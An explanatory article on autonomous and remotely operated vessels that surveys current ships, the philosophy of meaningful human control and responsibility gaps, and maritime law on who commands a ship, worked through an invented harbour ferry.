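# Human control over self-steering vessels: stop buttons, overrides and who answers for harm

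## Who does what on a vessel that steers itself?

An autonomous vessel is a boat or ship whose equipment can decide and carry out control actions, under stated conditions, without a human. Its software builds a picture of the surroundings from radar, cameras, satellite positioning and other ships' identification signals, then plans a route and sends commands to the rudder and engines. A shortage of crew is one of the main commercial motives for autonomous vessels. Krogness's *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* cites a 2021 industry estimate that shipping would lack around 89,000 officers by 2026. Only a limited number of ships sail fully crewless or under remote control, though trials are multiplying, according to *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a news release from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for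 shipping.

A vessel that steers itself still depends on people. Some choose the route or build the software, others may monitor the vessel from shore, and there may be passengers aboard. If the vessel hits a quay, investigators and injured people will want to know which of them could have prevented it. Stop buttons and overrides affect the answer, because a person who could have stopped the vessel is in a different position from one who could only watch.

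### Automated, remotely operated, autonomous

On an automated vessel, equipment performs a control task while a person on board stays in charge. One current example is ST Sailing Pro, a product for inland shipping. The captain enters a destination and an arrival time, and the system continuously works out the course and engine power, allowing for locks, currents and water levels. The system steers and sets the propulsion, but according to MarineLink's *Shipping Technology Launches ST Sailing Pro, Introducing Automatic Propulsion Control*, the captain supervises at all times.

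A person still steers a remotely operated vessel, but from a remote operations centre, a control room usually on land. Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre Norwegian craft that maps and inspects the seabed, works this way with nobody on board.

An autonomous vessel needs no such person for the tasks its equipment covers. IMO counts a ship as autonomous if its technology is "designed and verified to control actions without human intervention". An authority approves the whole vessel for certain waters, weather and traffic, and these limits form its operational envelope. When the vessel can no longer stay within them, it should enter a fallback state, a predefined and tested condition such as holding position. IO+'s *Unmanned ships will be performing more and more work at sea* (2026) describes a simple version in two survey boats that the offshore company DEME has ordered for 2027. After a malfunction,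 the boats can either continue in a controlled manner or switch to a safe state on their own.

An autonomous vessel can steer itself, while an uncrewed vessel has nobody aboard, and the two are easy to confuse. Reach Remote 1 is uncrewed, but people ashore can steer it. The Japanese ferry Olympia Dream Seto can steer itself but still carries a crew. Two 2026 articles from the Nippon Foundation, the charity that funds Japan's national programme, describe the programme's goal differently. *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* gives it as autonomous navigation in 50% of domestic shipping by 2040, a target a shipping line could meet with a full crew on every ship. *World’s First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan* describes it as making half the domestic coastal fleet crewless.

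A ship can also use more than one mode on a single voyage. In a Norwegian trial in 2023, the cargo ship Eidsvaag Pioner sailed for 13 hours, about 160 nautical miles, from Averøy to a fish farm and back. gCaptain's *Fish Farm Support Vessel Completes Complex Autonomous Voyage in Norway* reports that the test combined remote and autonomous operation at different stages. "Autonomous" therefore describes part of a voyage better than it describes a ship, and anyone asking who was in control has to specify when.

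A ship's label can also change as it gains approval. Japan inspects autonomous ships twice, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Automated Passenger Ferry (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2025). A ship that passes the first inspection, at the design stage, becomes an "initial" autonomous vessel, on which humans must still intervene in every task of the navigation system. It can operate as an autonomous ship only after passing the second. Olympia Dream Seto passed the first inspection in July 2025 and the second that December.

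### The people

The master is the person legally in command of a ship. The master traditionally works on the bridge, but IMO's new code for autonomous cargo ships allows the master to be ashore and still have overall responsibility. A remote operator is a qualified person who supervises or steers a vessel from a remote operations centre. Different people can do these two jobs. Massterly, a Norwegian company that runs self-steering cargo ships, separates them in slides available from SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute. In the slides, the master is the supervisor and has ultimate responsibility for the ship's safety. The officer on watch is the operator, who manages the bridge team and answers to the master for safe navigation.

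An attendant is employed to look after the trip on board and may hold a stop control, but does not normally steer. A passenger has no duty to operate the vessel. The owner of a private boat is harder to classify, because an owner who sits in the cockpit while the boat steers itself may look like a passenger but may also be the master. The owner has also decided what equipment to buy, whether to maintain it and whether to go out that day.

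Besides the people on the water, several organisations are involved. The operating company runs the service, hires the operators and decides how many vessels each of them watches. The manufacturer, often more than one company, builds the vessel or its control system. The flag state is the country where the vessel is registered, and its maritime authority certifies the vessel. Even a small ferry can involve most of these organisations. Estelle, a 12.2-metre boat in Stockholm, has two Norwegian owners (the ferry company Torghatten and the software firm Zeabuz), a Swedish operator called Zeam, a Norwegian builder and a Swedish flag, according to Baird Maritime's *VESSEL REVIEW*.

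Andrews (2024), in *Accountability in an autonomous era*, interviewed two specialists who expect more parties to have a role. One of them, Ross Macfarlane, points out that present law treats the master as the accountable person on site. For a ship with no captain on board, he looks to aviation, where an "accountable manager" is responsible to the regulators for an incident anywhere in the world. He adds that if a ship's control centre is not certified in the country the ship is about to enter, a different centre would have to take over on the way. He also asks whether a company that assembles systems from many suppliers is the responsible one.

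### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

The sentence "she is responsible" can mean three different things. It can mean that she is accountable, so she must explain her conduct and accept consequences for it. It can mean that she is morally responsible, so she deserves blame or credit. Or it can mean that she is liable, so she has a legal duty to pay or undergo punishment.

Suppose a self-steering ferry scrapes a moored sailing boat because the ferry's position sensor is wrong. The evening before, a technician noticed that the sensor was drifting but signed it off anyway so he could go home. The remote operator saw nothing unusual on her screen. The technician deserves blame because he knew about the problem and could have acted. The operator is accountable even if she made no mistake. She has to tell investigators what she saw and did, and accept the result, which might be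 a review of her shifts. The company may be liable for the repair even though none of its managers knew about the faulty sensor.

If the error had come instead from two suppliers' programs interacting in a way neither supplier could have foreseen, the sailor might still feel that somebody must be to blame, but nobody would have had enough control or knowledge to deserve it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and it remains even if an insurer pays for the hull.

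The opposite mistake is to hold whoever is closest responsible. *Griper kapteinen inn når en selvkjørende ferge feiler?* ("Does the captain step in when a self-driving ferry fails?"), an opinion piece in the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, imagines a ferry that crashes into the quay because nobody took over in time, and asks whether the technology, the company or the human is at fault. It argues that the maritime industry often blames the captain, even when technology or organisation helped to cause the accident. This is the writers' judgement rather than a count of cases, but it explains why giving someone a stop button can also expose them to blame.

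### From a call for help to a decision not to sail

People on and around a vessel can hold controls of very different strength. Here they run from the weakest to the strongest.

| Control | What the person does | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Call for help | Speaks to the operator or a rescue service | Everything: someone else must understand and act |
| Stop request | Signals to the operator or the system to halt | Whether and when to halt, since the receiver can refuse or delay |
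| Emergency stop | Ends the current motion command at once, without anyone's approval | What the vessel does next |
| Override | Takes over a function that the system or another operator is running | Any function the person has not taken over |
| Decision not to sail | Keeps the vessel at the quay | Nothing, as far as that voyage is concerned |

The order reflects how much of the vessel's movement one person can decide alone, not usefulness. Calling for help, for example, does more for a passenger with chest pains than stopping in the middle of a harbour. An emergency stop needs no one's consent, but it only cancels a command, and a boat without thrust still drifts. An override lets a person steer clear of danger if they have the skill and enough time. Takeover time, the interval from an alert to effective control by someone who understands the situation, can be longer than the emergency.

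Deciding not to sail removes the danger altogether, but the decision comes early, when people know least about what will go wrong. A master or a company can keep the vessel in port, while a passenger can only stay ashore.

A button labelled "stop" may only send a control room a request to stop the vessel. Writers on autonomous systems use a stricter standard, which they call meaningful human control. The system must respond to relevant human reasons, and others must be able to trace its conduct to a person who can answer for it. Even a working stop button may not meet that standard.

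### Who is still on board in late 2026

The vessels that have gone furthest in removing people are working craft that carry neither passengers nor freight. According to WorkBoat365, a support vessel stayed near Reach Remote 1 during its first months so that people could observe it, before Norway issued a permit that opened the final phase towards full certification. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026) reports that Norway has since certified the vessel, and that the British and Norwegian authorities worked together to find a legal route for it to inspect offshore installations in UK waters. Ocean Infinity, a marine survey company, operates several uncrewed surveillance vessels at once in the Middle East from one onshore control centre. Haagensen, an Ocean Infinity executive who therefore has an interest in the model,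 concedes in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* (2026) that it is more demanding than ordinary seafaring, because nobody can step in physically when something breaks.

Cargo ships are losing their crews more slowly, one job at a time. Marit, an all-electric vessel operated by ASKO, was built to cross the Oslofjord without a crew. SINTEF reported that in June 2026 it still had two people on board, who could take control if necessary, while it awaited final approval. Ship Technology's *Kongsberg steps up autonomous shipping project* recorded an earlier reduction on an ASKO ship, from six crew to three over about a year and a half.

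Engineers were the first crew members to move ashore. WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* lists the steps as approval for shore-based operation of one vessel in July 2025, two vessels per operator in October, and a trial with three from February 2026. In that trial a technician ashore, Kenneth Vestly, coordinated with bridge teams aboard Marit, her sister ship Therese and the container ship Yara Birkeland. By the summer, Krogness writes, one chief engineer ashore was overseeing three ships. The companies next want approval to move the navigator ashore, and after that the captain. One person now looks after three vessels in daily service, but only their machinery, and there are still people on each bridge.

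The Norwegian operator Fjord1 (2024) announced a contract for four self-steering ferries between Lavik and Oppedal, with 23 functions to automate. The schedule in WorkBoat365 listed automatic crossing and docking for 2027 and autonomous navigation for 2028. Fjord1 took over the route on 1 September 2026 without the new ferries, and four existing ones are covering the first months. Shippax's *Fjord1 to begin operations on busy E39 corridor* (2026) reports that delays at the Turkish shipyard held up the new ferries and that delivery is expected during the autumn. Each ferry will then be tested before it enters service.

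The self-driving ferry Estelle has carried passengers in Stockholm since June 2023. At the launch, a captain oversaw the boat without needing to touch the controls, according to Digital Journal's *First self-driving urban ferry sets sail in Stockholm*. Torghatten said at the time that an operator would be on board initially, but that it aimed eventually to supervise the ferry from shore. The wheelhouse has a helm station, so the operator is more than an attendant. No public source shows that the operator has since moved ashore. RISE, a Swedish research institute, is still studying how such ferries and their control centres should prepare for emergencies.

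Japan's Olympia Dream Seto is the largest self-steering passenger vessel of the group. It is 66 metres long, carries up to 500 people and makes four round trips a day between Okayama and the island of Shodoshima. In a demonstration on 10 December 2025, the ferry steered around ships deliberately placed in its path and docked by itself while the captain only watched a monitor. The Japan News' *Autonomous Passenger Ship Connects Mainland with Remote Island in Seto Inland Sea* (2026) reports that crew members stay on board to monitor trips and respond to emergencies. They can override the system by hand.

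It is less clear how much of the daily service runs in that hands-off way. The Nippon Foundation dated the start of commercial autonomous navigation to December 2025. A month later, it wrote that fully automated commercial voyages would begin by the end of March 2026, as the crew grew used to the system. By that month, three cargo ships had passed the government's inspection, and two shore centres, one of them mobile, could support several vessels at once. The announcements do not include a count of sailings that crews completed without touching the controls.

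### An example ferry

All the passenger vessels described here have sailed with someone on board who could take over. Their developers are working towards sailing without that person. That case is harder, and an invented ferry makes it easier to examine.

An imaginary electric ferry, 12 metres long and about the size of Estelle, is crossing a harbour with 12 passengers and no crew. It has a stop control on the cabin wall, and a remote operator ashore watches it and two other ferries. It moves through the water at 3 metres per second, a little under 6 knots, in a current of 0.5 metres per second. These figures are illustrative, chosen as round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

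At 3 metres per second, the ferry covers its own length in four seconds. It passes the quay at 3.5 metres per second with the current and 2.5 against it. If it loses all thrust, it slows until it is drifting with the current at 30 metres per minute.

Staffing in the example is thinner than in any of the Norwegian plans. In those plans, as Krogness describes them, a second shore crew takes over responsibility if several ships run into trouble at once. The operator in the example has no such backup. IMO's code covers only cargo ships, so it doesn't settle whether that operator is also the ferry's master. The passengers have had no training, and whoever sits nearest the wall control is there by chance. Depending on the wiring, pressing the control either cuts the motion command directly and stops the boat, or sends a signal to the operator, who decides whether to stop.

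## What must a person know and be able to do to be in control?

The passenger beside the wall control on the example ferry can press it, but whether that puts the passenger in control of the ferry depends on what "control" requires. Much of the thinking on this comes from an argument about weapons. The British government had promised that a human would stay in control of them, and critics asked what that human would be doing.

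### From weapons to transport

In March 2013 a British minister told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". *Killer Robots* (2013), a briefing by Article 36, a British campaign group on weapons law, compared this promise with the Ministry of Defence's doctrine. According to the doctrine, an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based on its own sensors, without human authorisation, if its control system properly applied the laws of war. Somebody would still have set the mission's limits, so a minister could claim that a human was in control.

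Article 36 considered this too little and called for "meaningful" human control, with three requirements. The operator needs enough information about the target area, the reasons for proposing a target and the likely effects. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The group applied these requirements to each attack, so launching a weapon that then makes several attacks by itself would not qualify. In a later briefing for members of Parliament, Article 36 (2015) said that control has to mean more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

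*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little judgement, however many parts of the weapon she controls, while automation can sometimes carry out human judgement. The paper separates direct control, such as an operator's power to override the machine, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the machine's performance. US transport policy leaned towards indirect control. Federal guidance on automated vehicles stopped assuming that a car needs a human driver, although some states still required one.

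Transport researchers also took up the phrase "meaningful human control". Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, date it to a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, though the campaign group Article 36 had used it two years earlier. They contrast it with operational control, the ability to work a vehicle's steering, brakes and engine. They argue that in car accidents, drivers often nominally had operational control but had no meaningful control in the emergency.

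As the phrase "meaningful human control" spread, people stopped saying what the human was supposed to control. UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, noted that it could mean control over a weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack. The same ambiguity applies to vessels, since one person decides whether a ferry sails today and someone else may decide whether it passes ahead or astern of a particular kayak.

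### The responsibility gap

Control matters because it is unfair to blame people for things they could not control. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) gives three conditions for holding a person responsible for an action. She must know the relevant facts, be able to decide freely, and have suitable alternatives.

Matthias argues that for ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who meets these conditions. It specifies how the machine will behave, and an operator who accepts it takes over control from the manufacturer. The manual can be unwritten, as it is for a candle. The person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house in normal use, but the maker is responsible if it explodes, because nobody expects candles to do that.

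Matthias then describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars. A sandstorm blocks the view, the radio signal takes 20 minutes, and the vehicle falls into a hole. No one is to blame, so society absorbs the loss, for instance through taxes or insurance. In a second version, the vehicle steers itself and learns from each stretch of ground it crosses. It also falls into a hole, but this time the operator gave no command. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle made the wrong choice because of data it collected after landing. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, and he finds another in the case of a lift that learns from experience and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour.

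The ferry's remote operator has a much faster signal than the Mars technician, but a poor picture and a late alert could leave her with just as few alternatives. Whether she faces Matthias's second case depends on the software. If it stays as the authority approved it, the operational envelope serves much of the purpose of his manual, because the company can use it to see where and in what conditions the vessel will behave as expected. The company can rely on the envelope less if the software keeps learning in service.

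Fixed software can surprise people too. Matthias notes that a neural network contains no list of what it has learned, so engineers can only test its behaviour from outside. Calvert and colleagues report that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) put more weight on this opacity than on learning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps in responsibility. After a ferry collision, there may be nobody who deserves blame (a culpability gap). The operator may be unable to explain, even to herself, why she relied on the system (a gap in moral accountability), and a public agency may be unable to explain its decisions to citizens (a gap in public accountability). The fourth is a gap in active responsibility, which can exist before anything goes wrong. It occurs when engineers, managers or operators are unaware of their duties, or lack the ability or motivation to meet them. An inquiry that looks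 only for a culprit will miss this gap, although it is the easiest to close before harm occurs.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft, turned the idea of meaningful human control into two conditions for designers. They start from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone whose phobia keeps him indoors while a neighbour needs help fails the first requirement, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the "mechanism" to include the machines through which people act.

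Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A good record is not enough to show this. They describe an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting the snow behind the wolves. Similarly, if the ferry's software recognised kayaks by their bright colours, it could pass a summer of tests among club kayaks and then miss a grey one.

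To rule out such luck, the authors borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and ask what the system would do if things were different. For kayaks, two statements would have to hold across a wide range of light, weather and traffic:

- If there were a kayak ahead, the system would register one.
- If there were no kayak ahead, the system would not register one.

The ferry's behaviour must also change if the relevant human reasons change. No sensor is perfect, so somebody has to decide how much reliability is enough for the purpose.

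The reasons must be human, but they need not belong to the person nearest the controls. On this account, an automated car should obey all the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions of the road, but perhaps not one driver's own interpretation of them. If a ferry keeps to the harbour speed limit when a passenger who is late for work wants it to go faster, it is responding to the harbour authority's reasons and can still satisfy tracking. Deciding whose reasons count is a moral judgement on which people can disagree. Satisfying tracking does not make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under control and is therefore culpable.

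Engineers can improve tracking without changing the software. Separate lanes would keep cyclists out of the way of automated cars, and a harbour could similarly close a channel to small craft.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Responsibility can trace back to an earlier moment, as it does for a drunk driver who could not drive properly when they crashed but had chosen to drink.

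The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. On the ferry, an engineer might know that the cameras lose small boats in heavy rain but consider the weather the operator's responsibility. The operator accepts this but believes the cameras cope with rain. Together they know everything necessary, but neither satisfies the tracing condition, and a collision in the rain would fall into a responsibility gap.

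On this account, users have a duty to prevent this by checking beforehand whether the system will allow them to do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible. The ferry's operator would need to find out before her shift what she will see in rain, and the builder would need to have made that information easy to find.

#### A button without control

Suppose the wall control is a true emergency stop. A passenger sees a child in a moored dinghy, directly ahead and down-current, and presses the control. The ferry slows, then drifts with the current towards the dinghy. The passenger wanted the ferry to keep clear of the child, but the control could only transmit "stop", so the ferry did not track that reason. The drift does not trace to the passenger either, because they did not know that a stopped ferry keeps moving and nobody had warned them that others might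 hold them responsible for it. The passenger was therefore not in meaningful control of the ferry, even though the control worked as its makers intended.

Professionals can be in a similar position when they operate dynamic positioning, a system many ships use to hold themselves in place automatically. Calvert and colleagues report that operators described the work as "99% boredom and 1% panic", because many alarms sounded at once when something went wrong and it was hard to get an overview. Findings from accidents included poor training and poor understanding of how the whole system worked, which Calvert and colleagues treat as a failure of tracing.

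A designer, by contrast, can meet much of the standard without touching the controls. Suppose an engineer wrote the rule that the ferry must give small craft 20 metres of room. The ferry responds to her reasons on every crossing, even when she isn't monitoring it. If she also knows where the rule fails, and accepts that people may blame her when it does, the ferry's conduct can be traced to her as well. A company contributes by choosing the staffing and paying for training, but it cannot satisfy the tracing condition by itself, because the condition requires a human being who has this understanding.

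### How an inspector could check

Neither condition specifies what an inspector should check on a vessel. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) tries to fill that gap with nine principles derived from work on weapons, cars, surgical robots and decision-making software. Two of them are tracking and tracing, and the table illustrates the other seven on the example ferry.

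| Principle | What it requires | Illustration on the ferry |
|---|---|---|
| Near and distant control | Include people who shape the system from afar as well as those close to its operation | List the builder and the harbour authority alongside the operator |
| Whole-system view | Examine the subsystems and how they interact | Include the radio link and the control room as well as the boat |
| Design and evaluation | Use the standard to design the system and again to judge it in service | Review real crossings as well as drawings |
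| Updating | Use what people learn to improve the technology, the rules and the training | After a near miss, establish who can change what |
| Broad involvement | Bring in the people with a stake in the system | Consult kayak clubs and disabled passengers |
| Joint control | Make the roles of human and machine explicit | Write down who may restart the ferry after a stop |
| Redundancy | Build in safeguards against failure | Name the person who acts when the operator is busy |

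Redundancy was not part of the earlier theory. Calvert adds it because a failure in a safety-critical system can be catastrophic.

The check has five parts. First, the inspector maps the subsystems and sorts them by how close they are to the vessel's operation. Second, the inspector evaluates how well each person or program close to the operation can exert control and how each could improve. Third, the inspector evaluates designers, regulators and other distant parties in the same way, including whether they can realistically change the system once it is running. Fourth, the inspector traces the chain of control from each of these people to the vessel and checks whether they have the knowledge and ability they need, perhaps shown by a licence. Finally, the inspector assesses how well the vessel's behaviour fits human intentions and reasons.

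On the example ferry, the fourth part would quickly expose a weakness, because the chain runs through a single operator. The last part is harder. Calvert admits that the framework captures tracking less easily than tracing, since somebody must first define and validate the relevant reasons for each system. He also doesn't set a score that a system must reach, and says numerical measures are still being researched and vary by field. The method is currently better at showing where the chain lacks a person than at proving that a vessel is under control.

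### Control as closeness to each decision

Albrecht, Braun and colleagues (2025), a group based mainly at the German Aerospace Center, take a narrower view in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*. They consider control meaningful when a person is close enough to the system's individual decisions to be genuinely responsible for them. That person must be significantly involved in the decisions and have the expertise to evaluate them.

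They grade three arrangements, using terms from European Commission guidelines on AI:

- In the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. A remote operator who had to approve each change of course would be an example. This fits meaningful control best.
- On the loop, people intervene during design and monitor the system in use, much as the example ferry's operator does. Albrecht and colleagues accept this where the ethical stakes are lower.
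- In command, a person only decides when and how to use the system, like a manager who opens the ferry service each morning. They reject this as meaningful control, because no human controls the individual decisions made after the ferry leaves the quay.

The ferry manager's case shows how far apart the two accounts are. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that control does not require closeness in space or time, so on their account the manager might be in control. They had to defend this view in the weapons debate, where some authors demanded a human decision just before each attack. Roorda replied that commanders had done enough if they followed proper targeting procedures before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that distance alone does not remove control, but doubt that commanders following today's procedures would understand the weapons well enough. A ferry manager would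 likewise have to show that they understand the ferry well enough.

Close human involvement also has problems, which Albrecht and colleagues acknowledge. One is rubber-stamping, where a person approves decisions they lack the expertise or time to assess. An operator who clicks "accept" every few seconds for three ferries is in the loop but controls very little. Another is automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight, even against one's own better judgement. According to the studies the group cites, it affects experts too, and people are unaware of it as it happens, so hiring better operators will not remove it.

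The third barrier is communication. Bandwidth at sea is low, and radio hardly works under water, where the alternatives are short cables or slow acoustic signals. A harbour ferry, on the surface and close to shore, should have less trouble with this than a submersible. But on either vessel, a skilled person on board would notice odd vibrations, unusual sounds and how the hull responds to the helm, and sensors do not capture all of this. Without that information, a remote operator may still manage to intervene, but less safely, according to the paper.

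These barriers stem from a dilemma. People automate tasks partly to make them faster or to keep humans out of danger. If a human must then evaluate every decision, either the machine slows to human speed or the human's approval becomes a formality. Matthias had noticed the same problem with a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. Requiring an expert to verify each result would defeat the purpose, since a hospital with that expert would not need the program.

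Albrecht and colleagues conclude that meaningful control is incompatible with the highest levels of autonomy. Where a responsibility gap would be intolerable, as with weapons, they would replace autonomous systems with software that only supports human decisions. Elsewhere, they would accept other safeguards if the risk is demonstrably low, and they find it hard to say what ethical objection would then remain.

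For a passenger ferry, that demonstration would have to cover what happens after an accident as well as how often accidents occur. Calvert and colleagues report a 2017 review in which Wróbel and others considered how 100 shipping accidents might have gone on an autonomous ship. The reviewers judged that groundings would have been less likely, but that groundings and fires would have had worse consequences with nobody on board to deal with them.

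### Is closeness the only way to close the gap?

Albrecht and colleagues call meaningful human control "the only answer to the problem of Responsibility Gaps" developed so far. Since they define it as a person's closeness to decisions, the problem would have no answer for highly autonomous vessels. Tracing is already another answer, because the responsible person can be anywhere along the chain, including in the design office.

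Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. They think that too many people are usually responsible for harm from AI, and that the difficulty is dividing responsibility among them. Their view fits many likely ferry accidents. If the ferry hits a kayak while the operator is busy elsewhere, the manager who assigned her three boats, the engineer who accepted the cameras and the official who approved the service all had some part in it. The view fits less well when two suppliers' programs interact in a way no one could have foreseen, because then nobody meets Matthias's condition of knowing the relevant facts.

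Others close the gap in advance by arguing that users take on responsibility when they let a machine act on their behalf. They reason that a machine has no right to act freely, so it acts only with a user's permission. Similarly, in Fischer and Ravizza's theory, people who knowingly settle an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. This is a strong argument for holding a ferry company responsible, because the company chose to run the service without crew and profits from it. It gives no reason to hold passengers responsible, since they authorised nothing.

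Calvert discusses a 2019 proposal by Cummings to certify automated systems for the tasks at which they outperform people, instead of insisting on human control. Cummings notes that people make mistakes when working with automation. Calvert replies that certifiers are humans with a role in the chain, so certification is a form of tracing. He is right if the official who signs the certificate understands the vessel and expects to answer for it, but not if signing is a formality.

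Calvert and colleagues attribute the most radical suggestion to Danaher, that human responsibility may not be necessary at all. This could look like Matthias's first Mars accident, where society pays and nobody is at fault. Calvert and colleagues answer that our world does not currently work this way, but that does not show that current practice is right. Still, an insurance payment would not explain to an injured kayaker why the ferry failed to stop, or require anyone to fix the cameras.

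Closeness is therefore one of several answers. The barriers that Albrecht and colleagues describe still matter for each answer, because a distant manager or certifier can also approve something without understanding it.

### A working test

The following test combines these accounts. It is a synthesis, and none of the authors proposes it in this form. A person is in control of a particular outcome if, at some point when it could still be changed, they have all five of these:

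- Information: they know, or can readily see, the facts that matter, including what the system is doing.
- Understanding: they know what the system can and cannot do, what their own action will cause, and that others may hold them responsible for it.
- Time: they can notice, decide and act before the outcome is fixed.
- Authority: they may act on their own judgement, and they know it.
- Effective means: they have an action available that would change the outcome for the better.

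The requirements for information and understanding come from Article 36, Matthias and the tracing condition. The requirement for time is meant to prevent rubber-stamping. The requirement for authority reflects Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's remark that control also depends on a person's recognised position in a system of duties. The requirement for effective means restates Matthias's demand for real alternatives and includes part of the tracking condition, because a control that doesn't let a person act on their reason is not effective for that purpose.

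All five conditions are necessary, and having more of one does not make up for lacking another. Neither an expert with two seconds left nor a novice with ten minutes is in control. The test applies to one outcome at a time, so a person can control whether the ferry stops without controlling where it drifts.

Suppose a grey kayak comes out from behind a moored barge, 45 metres ahead of the example ferry, and the software does not detect it. The same current carries both vessels, so the ferry closes at 3 metres per second and reaches the kayak in 15 seconds. The ferry needs some of that time to slow down. Suppose also, for comparison, that the company has put an attendant on board.

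| Condition | Passenger by the wall control | Attendant | Remote operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | May see the kayak, but cannot tell whether the ferry has detected it | Can see the kayak, and knows what the ferry has detected only if there is a display | Has camera and sensor data, but may be looking at another ferry |
| Understanding | No training, and no idea what follows a stop | Depends on the training | Qualified, though she may overrate the cameras |
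| Time | Very little for someone who has to work out what the control is for | Enough if watching the water, too little if helping someone at the back | Enough if she is already watching, perhaps none if she needs an alert |
| Authority | Unclear unless a notice explains it | Yes, if the company allows a stop without asking | Yes |
| Effective means | Can stop the ferry or only ask for a stop, depending on the wiring | Can stop the ferry if the wall control does, but cannot steer | Can slow down or steer away while the link works |

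However the stop button is wired, the passenger doesn't understand the ferry well enough to pass the test for being in control, and probably lacks the time and authority too. A clear notice could settle whether passengers are allowed to press the button, but it could not teach a stranger in a few seconds how the ferry behaves after a stop. Pressing it may still be the best thing anyone on board can do, even though the passenger is not in control by this test.

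The attendant can be in control of stopping the vessel, but not of anything else. This requires training that covers drift, a position near the stop control, and permission to use it without asking first. A company that provides only a uniform and a button leaves the attendant open to blame for harm they were not equipped to prevent.

The operator has the strongest means of control but is the least certain to be paying attention. On a quiet crossing she meets all five requirements. If another of her ferries needs help at the same moment, she may lack information and time, however skilled she is. Calvert and colleagues cite takeover times of 2 to 26 seconds for drivers of automated cars. With times in that range, she could take over well before this collision or well after it.

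The test also applies to the decision to give one operator three ferries, although the manager who made it was nowhere near the harbour. The manager had weeks to decide, and the authority and budget to hire a second operator. If the manager also knew how often two ferries need attention at once, and what the cameras miss when nobody is watching the screen, he or she was in control of the risk before the ferry left the quay.

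## Whom does the law put in command when nobody steers?

Maritime law has traditionally started with the ship and required a qualified person to be in charge of it, even though the manager who staffs a ferry service may control the service's risks.

### A master for every ship

Article 94 of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) sets the basic rule. Each flag state must effectively exercise jurisdiction and control over its ships. This includes ensuring that every ship is in the charge of a suitably qualified master and officers, and that the crew's qualifications and numbers are appropriate for the ship's type, size, machinery and equipment.

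The drafters had crewed ships in mind, but article 94 does not say where the master must be. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, da Luz argues that the test is whether the flag state's arrangements produce qualified and effective control. On that reading, a master ashore can satisfy the article. Its wording on crew numbers is more open to dispute. A flag state could argue that the appropriate number of people aboard a well-equipped ship is zero, and another state could object that the article requires at least some crew.

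Article 98 is harder to satisfy from shore. It obliges flag states to require their ships' masters to help people in danger at sea, and to go to rescue people in distress as fast as they reasonably can. A master in a control room can send a crewless ship towards someone in the water, but the ship also needs a way to lift that person out. Da Luz points out that appointing a master is not enough unless the ship and the control centre are designed for rescue.

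The collision regulations of 1972, known as COLREG, govern a vessel's conduct from minute to minute. Under rule 5, every vessel must at all times keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing" and by all other available means, to fully assess the situation and the risk of collision. Rule 8 requires vessels to act in ample time to avoid a collision and to follow good seamanship in doing so. Rule 2 adds that following the other rules does not excuse neglecting a precaution that the ordinary practice of seamen requires.

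Cameras and microphones can gather sights and sounds, but it is debatable whether they count as a lookout if no person appraises what they pick up. Good seamanship is also hard to program, because it means doing what experienced people do in circumstances that no rule foresaw. Under Rule 2, the vessel, its owner, its master and its crew cannot escape the consequences of neglect. The rule does not list remote operators or software companies, though a court might treat a remote operator as master or crew. Because it does list the owner, owners have never been able to leave all responsibility to the master.

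### The master under the MASS Code

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* keeps the role of master but changes where the master may be. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted it as resolution MSC.595(111) and invited governments to apply it from 1 July 2026. The Code is voluntary and mostly uses "should" where a binding treaty would use "shall". It supplements existing treaties. A self-steering ship must still comply with COLREG and has no privileges over conventional ships.

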